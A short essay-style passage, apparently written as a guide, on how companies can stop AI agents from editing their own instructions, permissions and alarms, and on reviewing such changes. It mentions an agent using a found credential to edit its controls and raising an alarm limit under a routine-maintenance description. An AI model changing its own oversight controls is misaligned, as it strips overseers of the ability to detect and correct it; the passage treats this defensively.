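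A company has more control over whether an agent can change itself than over whether the agent's actions can be undone. It can't undo the leak of a customer record, but it can block an agent from editing its own instructions, tools, permissions and alarms. This protection fails if the agent finds a credential that allows the edit, and it can't fully cover the agent's memory. Apart from these cases, a company whose agent can modify itself has usually either chosen to allow it or not checked.

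Human review is also more practical here than for most of an agent's work, because changes to an agent's own controls should be rare. If an AI manager makes 10,000 changes and 20 of them affect its own controls, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 20 will need 3 hours and 20 minutes. Finding those 20 is harder. In the borderline case, for example, the agent would probably have described the new alarm limit as routine maintenance, and that description would have been accurate.
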